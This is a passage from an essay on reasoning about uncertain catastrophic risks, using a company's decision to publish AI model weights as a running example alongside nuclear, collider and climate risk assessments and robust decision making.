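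The original argument must also pass the test of alternative causes. If other developers have already published models that are just as good at breaking into networks, a gang could carry out the same attack even if the company keeps its model on its servers, and the argument fails. The argument holds if the company's model is far ahead of published models and the company can block gangs from using it on its servers, at least until other developers catch up.

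One could argue that the company should publish the weights because medical researchers could use them to discover a treatment for a rare disease, and that discovery should happen.

This argument, which resembles the one about seawater, may fail the test of alternative causes, because the researchers might make the same discovery using the model on the company's servers. A supporter can strengthen it by adding that the research requires patient records that hospitals cannot legally send to an outside company, so the researchers have to retrain the model on a hospital's own computers. If no other published model would work, the research depends on having these weights.

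To apply the test of alternative effects, an opponent points out that anyone else with the weights can also retrain the model, perhaps to help make a dangerous pathogen. Preventing an epidemic is at least as urgent as treating a rare disease. If nobody can say which outcome is more plausible, the argument for publishing fails. The argument holds if experiments show that even a retrained model gives people hardly any help with the necessary laboratory work, and if similar models have already helped researchers find drugs.

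Both arguments fail as stated, but the right evidence could support either one, and might support both. The company would then have a specific reason to publish and a specific reason not to, and could not use either test to decide which matters more. It would at least know to investigate which models are already public, how quickly hospitals make repairs, and what people can do with a retrained copy. Hansson's marks of seriousness would also give it reason to focus on the pathogen, because an epidemic can spread across the world, whereas an attack on one hospital network is limited in space and time, however many patients it harms.

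### Which possibilities count

Hansson's tests compare possible outcomes, but we also need a way to decide which outcomes are possible. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), Betz describes a dilemma between two methods, modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) explains the difference. A modal inductivist calls a statement about the future possible only if we can infer from what we know that it is possible. A modal falsificationist lets people invent scenarios freely and keeps each one until it conflicts with what we know. The inductivist may overlook a surprise that nobody had grounds to expect, and the falsificationist may have to take almost any story seriously.

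To avoid choosing between these methods, Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, distinguishes different types of possibility. Applied to the publication of a model's weights, they look like this:

| Type of possibility | Relation to what we know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know | People keep using downloaded copies after the company withdraws the model |
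| Falsified | Someone has shown that it conflicts with what we know | The company remotely deletes every downloaded copy |
| Merely stated | Nobody has shown either | A gang uses a copy to cut off a country's electricity for a month |

As Betz explains, verifying a possibility means showing that it is consistent with our background knowledge, not that it will happen or is even likely. That knowledge can be mistaken, so a possibility may move from one type to another.

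Writing a detailed scenario is usually not enough to verify that it is possible, because the story may contradict a fact that its author does not know or has not considered. Most scenarios are therefore only stated possibilities until someone checks their assumptions. For example, participants in a tabletop exercise might find that an attack would close a hospital for a month. If the facilitator wrongly assumed that the hospital had no backup system, the exercise has not verified that possibility. Betz similarly argues that, for complex systems such as the climate, it is a substantial assumption that a computer model is good enough to verify possibilities.

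Distinguishing these types also makes choosing harder. One well-known decision rule is to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone using this rule to decide whether to publish the weights must first decide whether "possible" covers only verified possibilities or also merely stated ones. Including the merely stated ones may make the worst outcome far worse. Betz acknowledges that his scheme calls the standard rules into question. He also credits Hansson with observing that where we draw the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as the rule we choose.

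Jeroen Hopster argues in *Future value change* for a stricter standard, under which a possibility is realistic only if it is consistent with what we know and also has some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. His example of an unrealistic possibility is a future in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees, which is consistent with what we know but has no positive support. This standard would make lists of scenarios much shorter, but it brings back the inductivist's problem, because a truly new technology may cause harm through a mechanism that nobody understands yet.

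### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thinks that ethicists already spend too much time on remote possibilities. He says they often start a sentence with an "if" about a technology that might never exist and end it with a "then" about a consequence that we supposedly have to deal with now. By then, they are treating the technology as inevitable.

One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. He accepts that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But he rejects the further claim that anyone who doubts the research today, however unlikely it is to succeed, is therefore an accomplice to murder.

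A trend can also hide the "if". In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. But if the speed rose by the same number of bits each year, they would reach only about 22 letters a minute by then. The forecast works only if the speed keeps multiplying, and Nordmann sees no good reason to assume that it will.

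He contrasts this with global warming. People first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

The scientific evaluation in Hansson's second step is the best answer to this objection, because it examines the "if". The tests of alternative effects and alternative causes only compare one imagined consequence with another, so two people could apply them carefully to mind-reading implants without asking whether anyone can build one. The first step might make the problem worse, since it involves thinking of more possibilities. Hansson largely agrees with Nordmann about priorities. He thinks specialists in the ethics of brain research should worry less about mind reading and more about personality changes in patients with implants.

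The second step only partly answers the objection. Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, and scientific evaluation also takes time and attention, so someone still has to decide which possibilities deserve evaluation. People who wait for good evidence of a possibility may also start too late.

One of Nordmann's examples illustrates this risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that assuming human-level artificial intelligence was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so we should consider the possibility that people would build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that a lack of proof that something is impossible is not enough reason to take it seriously. This is a fair criticism of the inference, since the same reasoning would have justified preparing for polywater in 1969. But studying intelligent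 machines now looks like a much better use of ethicists' time than it did in 2007.

Nordmann's objection has less force once a technology exists. He exempts effects that people can already produce, and a company with a finished model can measure much of what the model does. The remaining "if" is what other people will do with it. The objection applies more strongly to rules for models that nobody has trained yet. Hannah Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, offers a guideline for such cases. We can learn something about professional duties by asking whether a surgeon should have to take a perfectly safe pill against tiredness. But a medical college cannot use the answer to decide what to recommend about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and works differently in different people. Similarly, imagining a model that turns any novice into an expert virologist can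 help a company decide what level of danger it would refuse to accept, but not whether a particular model reaches that level.

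## The view that scenarios must be turned into probabilities

When a company applies Hansson's tests and finds good reasons both for and against publishing a model's weights, many risk analysts would say it still needs probabilities.

Suppose it can delay the release only long enough to fix one of two problems. The first will almost certainly cost a few thousand customers a day's work. The second could help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. An epidemic is far worse than a lost day, but that alone does not tell the company which problem to fix, since almost any product could lead to a disaster by some route. If the epidemic has one chance in a thousand of happening, the company should obviously prevent it. If it has one chance in a trillion, the customers have the better claim. (The usual next step is to multiply each probability by how bad the outcome would be.)

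*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, concedes that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts have to extract them from experts' qualitative assessments. But when someone has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, there is no better basis for the decision.

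### Multiplying along a chain of events

Analysts usually estimate the probability of a scenario by splitting it into links. An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever things could go either way. In the hospital scenario, one path through the tree might have these links:

1. A gang that has downloaded the weights attacks a hospital network.
2. The attack gets past the network's defences.
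3. The hospital's staff fail to contain it.
4. The backup systems fail too, and the hospital closes.

If each link has a probability of 0.1 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, for one gang. If 1,000 gangs download the weights and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of them closes a hospital is almost 10 per cent.

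If the experts can say only that each link lies between 0.05 and 0.3, rather than that it is 0.1, multiplying the low values gives about 6 in a million and multiplying the high values gives about 8 in a thousand. A sixfold uncertainty about each link becomes a 1,300-fold uncertainty about the result. The result reaches those extremes only if all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the middle 90 per cent of results covers a range of about thirtyfold, assuming each link's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. But an expert who overrates criminals' skill at one step may well overrate it at all of them.

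The links can also depend on each other. An analyst who looks at each of four links separately might find that one gang in ten would attack, one in ten could get in, and so on. Multiplying these gives the path a probability of 1 in 10,000. But if the gangs that attack are mostly the skilled ones, each later link might have a probability of 0.5 once the earlier links have happened. The path then has a probability of 1 in 80, which is 125 times higher. If the same tenth of gangs would succeed at every link, the probability is 1 in 10. Dependence can also make the disaster less likely, for example if breaking in sets off an alarm that helps the staff contain the attack.

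### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, Emil Konopinski showed that this could not happen, though Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it a few hours before the test. Konopinski and two colleagues set out the argument in a report dated 1946.

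A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, whose radiation escapes because air is transparent. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the main finding, that the losses always exceed the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any under consideration could have produced such temperatures.

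Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. They could not do the same for their other untested premise, that the reaction would have to spread in the simple way they had modelled. They admitted a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself, and recommended further work.

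The report did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no basis in it for deriving one. In an interview published in 1959, however, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

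Compton's limit made sense as a statement of what he would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a chance of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, and people could have debated whether the bomb was worth that. The claim that the real chance was slightly lower had no basis. The physicists' comparison of energy gains and losses, with its assumptions stated, was much better evidence than Compton's number.

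### The Reactor Safety Study

Reactor engineers at least had failure records for many of the parts. But according to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they had mostly used fault trees to compare designs, because limited data and unforeseen mishaps could make the overall probabilities badly wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took some 60 people three years, went further and estimated the danger to the public from a whole industry.

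The team used event trees to follow each accident forwards. For example, after a cooling pipe breaks, the emergency cooling works or fails, and the containment building holds or leaks. They used fault trees to find the probability that a system such as the emergency cooling would fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The team then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations.

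The prediction that Hansson compared with experience, one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, came from this study. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant. They estimated that 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, and noted that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many. They left society to judge whether this risk was acceptable.

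Some of the premises could not be tested. The team could not prove that the trees included every important accident, though they thought a serious omission unlikely. They described failures with a shared cause as the most uncertain part of the work. They left sabotage out of the calculation because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. A reader who takes the total as the whole danger from reactors is therefore in effect treating sabotage as impossible. The same problem arises with AI misuse, where nearly every scenario begins with someone deciding to cause harm.

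The Commission later asked outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but the stated margins of error "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Shared causes of failure had probably made them too low, while ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency had made them too high. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a historical account, acknowledges that the summary presented the low probabilities so confidently that it hid this uncertainty.

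The engineering consultancy Science Applications, Inc. defended the Reactor Safety Study's numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. By contrast, Hansson's rough comparison shows meltdowns happening about 13 times as often as the study predicted.

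The event trees were more useful for showing which failures mattered most, which an event tree can do even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten. The study had identified small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, a small leak and a series of operator mistakes caused part of a reactor's core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

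Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts without adequate data still map the accident sequences, but state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to quantify what they cannot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement, according to its description of the method.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York began colliding gold nuclei, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical clump of matter that could, under certain assumptions, convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons for thinking this was impossible, but they also looked for a way to put an upper bound on its probability without relying on theory alone.

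Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If these collisions often made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. Arnon Dar and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million. They could not test their assumptions about how fast the strangelets would move, how long they would last and how they would interact with ordinary matter.

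Kent stresses that this figure, 2 in 100 million, is an upper bound and not an estimate, so the evidence is compatible with any lower probability, including zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the true probability is that high. With six billion people alive, that probability gives an expected death toll of 120, and Kent doubts that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from another group of physicists allowed for an expected death toll of 60,000.

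The people who produced the numbers also misinterpreted them. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But over that period, a risk of 2 in a billion per year adds up to an average of one destruction of the Earth.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a more general problem. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

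P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. We think there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The first term is almost exactly 1 in a billion. The second is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is therefore about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

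One chance in 1,000 is not a harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity.
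- The model may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, overlooked reactions involving one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- The calculation may contain a mistake, like the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

The argument about strangelets had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

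Uncertainty about an argument could in principle make a catastrophe less likely. But when the reported probability is 1 in a billion, nearly every other value is higher, so doubt pushes the total up. A more serious difficulty is that the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), about which we usually know very little. Keeping the other numbers in the example the same gives these totals:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
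|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 900 million |

We can use the formula to see when a more precise calculation would be pointless and an independent argument would help more. It does not measure how dangerous a collider is, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and correcting a mistake in arithmetic does not make strangelets any more likely to exist.

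The safety review for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, took the second approach. It addressed the worry that the machine would create dangerous microscopic black holes. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this danger. The first was that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones on Earth. The third was that if they were stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes are dangerous only if all three arguments fail. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three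 failing would be one in a million. But the arguments all use some of the same physics, so this multiplication needs the same caution as the one for the hospital.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Under the formula, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was flawed would make this figure almost irrelevant.

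### Putting numbers on AI misuse

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI, where they have far fewer records than reactor engineers had. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that the first estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation because many of the harms have no precedent. Expert elicitation is the use of formal methods to collect experts' judgements and combine them into probabilities. Splitting an attack into steps can also show researchers what to test. If attackers without AI almost always fail at one step, a model's ability to help with that step matters more than its general skill.

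*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that AI researchers have often developed scenarios and numerical estimates separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) brings them together in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of possible attacks.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, with little or no use of AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.
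4. Choose indicators, such as scores on standard tests of AI models, that could show how much a model helps attackers.
5. Estimate how a given score would change each factor in the risk model.
6. Combine the estimates across experts and factors.

Four cybersecurity experts helped select nine scenarios. Nine experts then estimated the effects of AI in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Large language models produced further estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values.

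When researchers compare each scenario with a baseline, they can be right about how many times greater a model makes the risk even if they are wrong about the absolute risk. In the four-link example, a model that doubles the probability of every link from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the risk 16 times greater. Doubling every link would have the same effect if the probabilities really started at 0.05.

The fifth step is the hardest to check because someone has to judge what a model's score on set problems means for a real gang facing defenders who adapt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records doubts about whether expert elicitation suits such new and technical questions, since few people understand both AI development and the area where the harm would occur. Some participants also worried that nobody had properly validated the use of language models in place of experts,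 though there was strong interest in trying it because experts are scarce and expensive.

The results so far are modest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes language models' estimates of cybersecurity risks as internally coherent and directionally plausible. In other words, the estimates fit together and move the way one would expect. A set of estimates that were all ten times too high could pass both tests. (How accurately human experts forecast such events is a separate question, on which there is experimental evidence.)

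When one model plays several experts, their opinions are not independent. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single language model simulate five experts who debated Germany's energy transition and turned the resulting storylines into numbers. The transcripts, more than 250,000 words long, let anyone trace how the panel reached each number. But the five simulated experts share whatever mistakes the model makes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different training.

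### False precision and the probability of a story

Climate scientists have argued about whether experts should assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC deliberately gave none of them a probability and presented them all as equally sound. Largely from these scenarios, it projected in 2001 that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

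The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year that decision-makers needed more than this. Planning for 5.8 °C makes sense if it is fairly likely but may be wasteful if it is extremely unlikely. He argued that if the experts did not assign probabilities, the people using the scenarios would, with less knowledge. Some might treat all 40 as equally likely, which would make the probability of high emissions depend on how many high-emission scenarios happened to be in the set.

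Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions also depend on people's choices, including how they respond to the forecasts. They thought that putting a number on a scenario would make the future seem more certain than it was.

They were right about individual scenarios. If a story has 30 details, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 1 in 800. A scenario that specifies the world's emissions year by year is far more detailed, and the chance that emissions will follow exactly that path is practically zero. The same is true of every path, including the one that emissions will actually follow. So someone who gives a detailed scenario a probability of 20 per cent cannot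 mean the story as written.

They can mean a class of stories. "Emissions in 2100 will be more than twice today's" covers many paths, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. In the hospital case, the class might be "within two years, some criminal group uses the published weights to close some hospital", regardless of the group, the hospital or the exact date. A detailed scenario can still help people estimate the probability of its class by showing one way it could happen, but they also have to consider the ways that nobody has written down. Adding up the risks of the nine cyberattack scenarios gives the total risk only if each scenario stands for a whole class of attacks, and the nine classes cover everything that matters without overlapping.

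This answers only part of the IPCC authors' objection. Experts can state the probability of a class on the assumption, already built into the 40 scenarios, that governments adopt no new climate policies. But they still have to judge how population and technology will develop, with no series of similar centuries to learn from. Schneider wanted the experts to give their probabilities as subjective judgements and explain how confident they were.

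A range is less misleading than a single figure, and even a very wide range can be enough to decide. In the four-link example, the estimates ran from about 6 in a million to 8 in a thousand. A company that refuses any risk above one in a million should not publish the weights, and one that accepts any risk below 1 in 100 can publish them. A company whose limit is 1 in 1,000 must either narrow the range or use a decision method that does not depend on where the true probability falls within it.

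## The view that scenarios are for comparing options, not predicting

A company that cannot tell whether the chance of an attack is 6 in a million or 8 in a thousand may still find an option that turns out acceptably either way. Planners in one tradition look for such options by using scenarios to test their plans. Engineers similarly design bridges to stand in many kinds of weather without forecasting it.

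The tradition goes back to RAND in the 1950s, where the strategist Herman Kahn described ways a nuclear war might start and develop. Nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers, and Kahn used the stories to show where leaders would face a choice and what might depend on their decision. Pierre Wack later led similar work at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, his team described futures in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose sharply, so that managers used to steady growth would think about what they would do. Prices did rise sharply in late 1973, but Wack cared more about changing the managers' assumptions than about predicting correctly.

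*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) repeats a similar story about Shell in the 1980s, when the company reacted quickly to a collapse in oil prices because its managers had already thought through a scenario that included one. Such stories are weak evidence because companies have little reason to publicise the scenarios that misled them. Experiments are a better guide to whether scenario planning works.

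In a typical exercise, a group lists the forces that could affect a decision and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. The group then builds three or four named stories around the top-ranked forces and tests its plans against them. Lempert and colleagues see two weaknesses. Any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary, and people tend to prefer plots that center on one dramatic event, so they may overlook problems that build up slowly. The group also has no systematic way to compare its plans once the stories are finished.

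### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making also tests plans against many futures, but uses a computer to generate and search them. A future here is a set of conditions outside the decision-maker's control, and a scenario is one future combined with one plan. The analysis may involve hundreds to millions of scenarios.

An option is robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of the different people involved. Analysts usually measure this by regret, which is the gap between an option's result in a given future and the best result any option would have had in that future.

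For the company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the method might work like this:

1. List the options, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the models that connect them. The options might be to publish now, publish in a year or keep the model on the company's servers. The uncertainties include how fast hospitals repair their software and how soon another developer publishes an equally good model. The measures might be patients harmed and research completed. The models are assumptions about how all of these affect each other, such as how many more attacks succeed for each month that repairs take.
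2. Run every option through every future.
3. Find the conditions under which each option fails. The company might learn that publishing now goes badly mainly when repairs take longer than three months and no comparable model is public.
4. Revise the options to deal with these failures, and test the new ones. For example, the company could publish only after the largest hospital networks have installed the repairs.
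5. Compare what the company would give up with each of the remaining options, and ask what it would have to believe to prefer one to another.

Risk analysts usually ask experts for probabilities first and then calculate which option is best. Here they leave probabilities until the last step, when they may need only one or two. If publishing remained the better option unless the chance of an attack exceeded 1 in 50, the company would not have to narrow its estimate.

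Lempert and colleagues distrust the usual order for two reasons when the uncertainty is deep. First, experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Second, when people disagree about a policy, each side can pick probabilities that favour the option it already wanted, so they end up arguing about numbers that nobody can check instead of what to do. Robust decision making lets the parties test an option against each other's expectations without first agreeing on whose are right.

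The options that survive are often adaptive, so they specify how to change course as information arrives. This counts against publishing a model's weights, because a company cannot take them back but can still publish later if it waits.

### An application to economic growth and pollution

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method by asking how the world economy could keep growing through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They used a simple computer model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South. Their options were policies to speed up "decoupling", the fall in pollution per unit of economic output. They judged the results by four measures, which differed in whether they covered only the North or the whole world and in how heavily they weighted the environment.

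The first promising option, Slight Speed-Up, raised the decoupling rate by one percentage point in both regions. It did well in almost all of the first futures the team examined when they used a measure that counted only the North's development. By the measure that counted the whole world and its environment, it failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than decoupling could offset. A much more aggressive policy, Crash Effort, succeeded in those futures but imposed needless costs in futures where pollution was falling anyway. The team tried 16 fixed policies like these, and every one failed badly over a wide range of futures by at least one measure.

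A policy called No Increase required decoupling to keep pace with economic growth from 2010 onwards. It looked robust until a computer search from 500 random starting points found futures in which it failed. In the worst of them, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and sticking to the target destroyed the South's economy. The team then revised the policy. The new version, Safety Valve, set the same target but relaxed it whenever the cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's output.

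To see how often Safety Valve failed, they sampled 5,000 combinations of assumptions and kept the 2,278 that gave plausible population figures. The policy had high regret in 51 of these, about 2 per cent. A separate search for its worst case found a future in which pollution grew unchecked and epidemics repeatedly devastated the South's population. The best alternative in that future wrecked the South's economy, which was still a poor result but a much less terrible one.

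The team next found that the policy that did best on average in the 51 bad futures was one that enforced looser targets whatever they cost. They calculated that decision-makers should switch to it only if they thought each bad future was nearly ten times as likely as each of the remaining futures. That would put the total chance of a bad future at a little under one in five.

Finally, they asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for the public, to suggest surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The experts proposed a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing we value. Only the breakthrough made much difference. When the team allowed for it, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the best alternative became an even looser policy. Decision-makers should now switch to that policy if they thought each of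 the 61 futures was about five times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 61 a combined probability of about one in eight.

Lempert and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not as policy advice. Wonderland has no education system, for example, so they could not test a policy of investing in schools. But the exercise does show how repeated attempts to break a policy can improve it. Safety Valve differs from No Increase only in its escape clause, which the team added because they had seen exactly how No Increase failed.

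Water managers have since applied the method to the Colorado River, which supplies seven American states. In *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022) point to a longer and more severe drought there than expected, widely differing projections of river flow and demand, and users with conflicting priorities.

### Robust against which futures?

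An option can look robust because the analysts left out the futures in which it fails. In the pollution study, Lempert and colleagues used Wonderland to reproduce one future from each of three families of scenarios that an international group of scholars had published earlier. In these families, the world spends the century carrying on much as before, collapses into "Barbarization", or adopts new values and lives more sustainably. Slight Speed-Up did well in all three futures by all four measures, so a planner with only those scenarios would have called it robust. But the policy failed catastrophically under slightly different assumptions about how Barbarization comes about.

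Running more futures does not help if they all come from a model that rules out the important ones. World3, the model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, had no prices to make people use less of a scarce resource or look for substitutes, and it tended to predict that the world economy would collapse. International Futures, a later model, was carefully designed to include markets and prices, so it cannot produce a future like Barbarization, in which markets and institutions break down. However many times an analyst runs it, the results cannot show whether a policy would prevent that breakdown.

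The sample also affects the final numbers. Suppose that wider assumptions about costs had put 102 bad futures in the sample instead of 51, with everything else the same. The point at which decision-makers should abandon Safety Valve would have fallen from nearly ten times as likely to about five times, although nothing about the world had changed. The total probability of a little under one in five would have stayed the same, so it is the better figure to give them. To use it, though, they have to estimate the probability of all bad futures together, including those left out of the sample.

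Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main weakness is the risk that the set of futures is too narrow. They advise including doubtful futures at the start, because analysts can later remove one that turns out to be both decisive and impossible, but cannot learn from one they never included. They also recommend using several models that embody rival theories, and inviting opponents of a policy to add the futures they fear. They consider no conclusion final, and someone who thinks Slight Speed-Up is too weak can challenge it by supplying a future in which it fails, without having to argue about its average performance.

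This is a good reply to people who disagree openly, since each of them can test the options against their own fears. It gives less protection against something none of them has thought of. Traditional risk analysis has the same problem (the Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, for example), but its practitioners do not claim to find options that hold up in almost any future.

If enough doubtful futures are included, every option fails in some of them, and someone has to decide which failures to disregard. Lempert and colleagues accept this, and decision-makers make that judgement in the final step of their method. The promise of policies that "work well no matter what happens", in the summary of a later magazine article, *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), goes too far. Safety Valve, the best policy in their own demonstration, did not work well in every future.

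The method is therefore most useful for finding out how an option fails and improving that option. A finding that an option is robust applies only to the futures tested.

### Storylines in climate science

Climate scientists who use storylines avoid the question of coverage by making a more limited claim. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future events plausibly could. They deliberately assign it no probability and focus on what drives the events and what would follow from them.

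The approach suits climate science because scientists know some parts of the problem much better than others. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, but scientists are much less certain how warming will change the winds that steer storms. So researchers can take a storm that once flooded a city, keep its path the same, and estimate how much rain it would bring if the world were two degrees warmer, without knowing whether such a storm will come again. If rainfall increases in line with water vapour, the storm would bring about 14 per cent more rain.

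Whether that is enough depends on the decision. An engineer checking whether the city's drains could cope with a repeat of the storm needs only the 14 per cent figure. An insurer setting premiums also needs to know how often to expect such storms. If warming made them half as frequent, their total rainfall over a century would be about 43 per cent lower, even though each storm was heavier.

Comparing options can also depend on how likely each scenario is. If one flood barrier protects the city better than another in every scenario and costs no more, the city can choose it without any probabilities. If the better barrier costs twice as much, the city has to consider how likely it is to need the extra protection. Setting likelihood aside is a good way to learn what an option would do, but decision-makers often have to return to it before they choose.

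### Rating a law through generated stories

Storylines also depend on a reliable way to work out what follows from an event. Physics provides one for rainfall, but nothing comparable exists for the effects of a new law, and some researchers have tried using a language model instead. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write pairs of stories about harm from generative AI in the news media, one without a particular law and one with it in force, and asked people to rate both.

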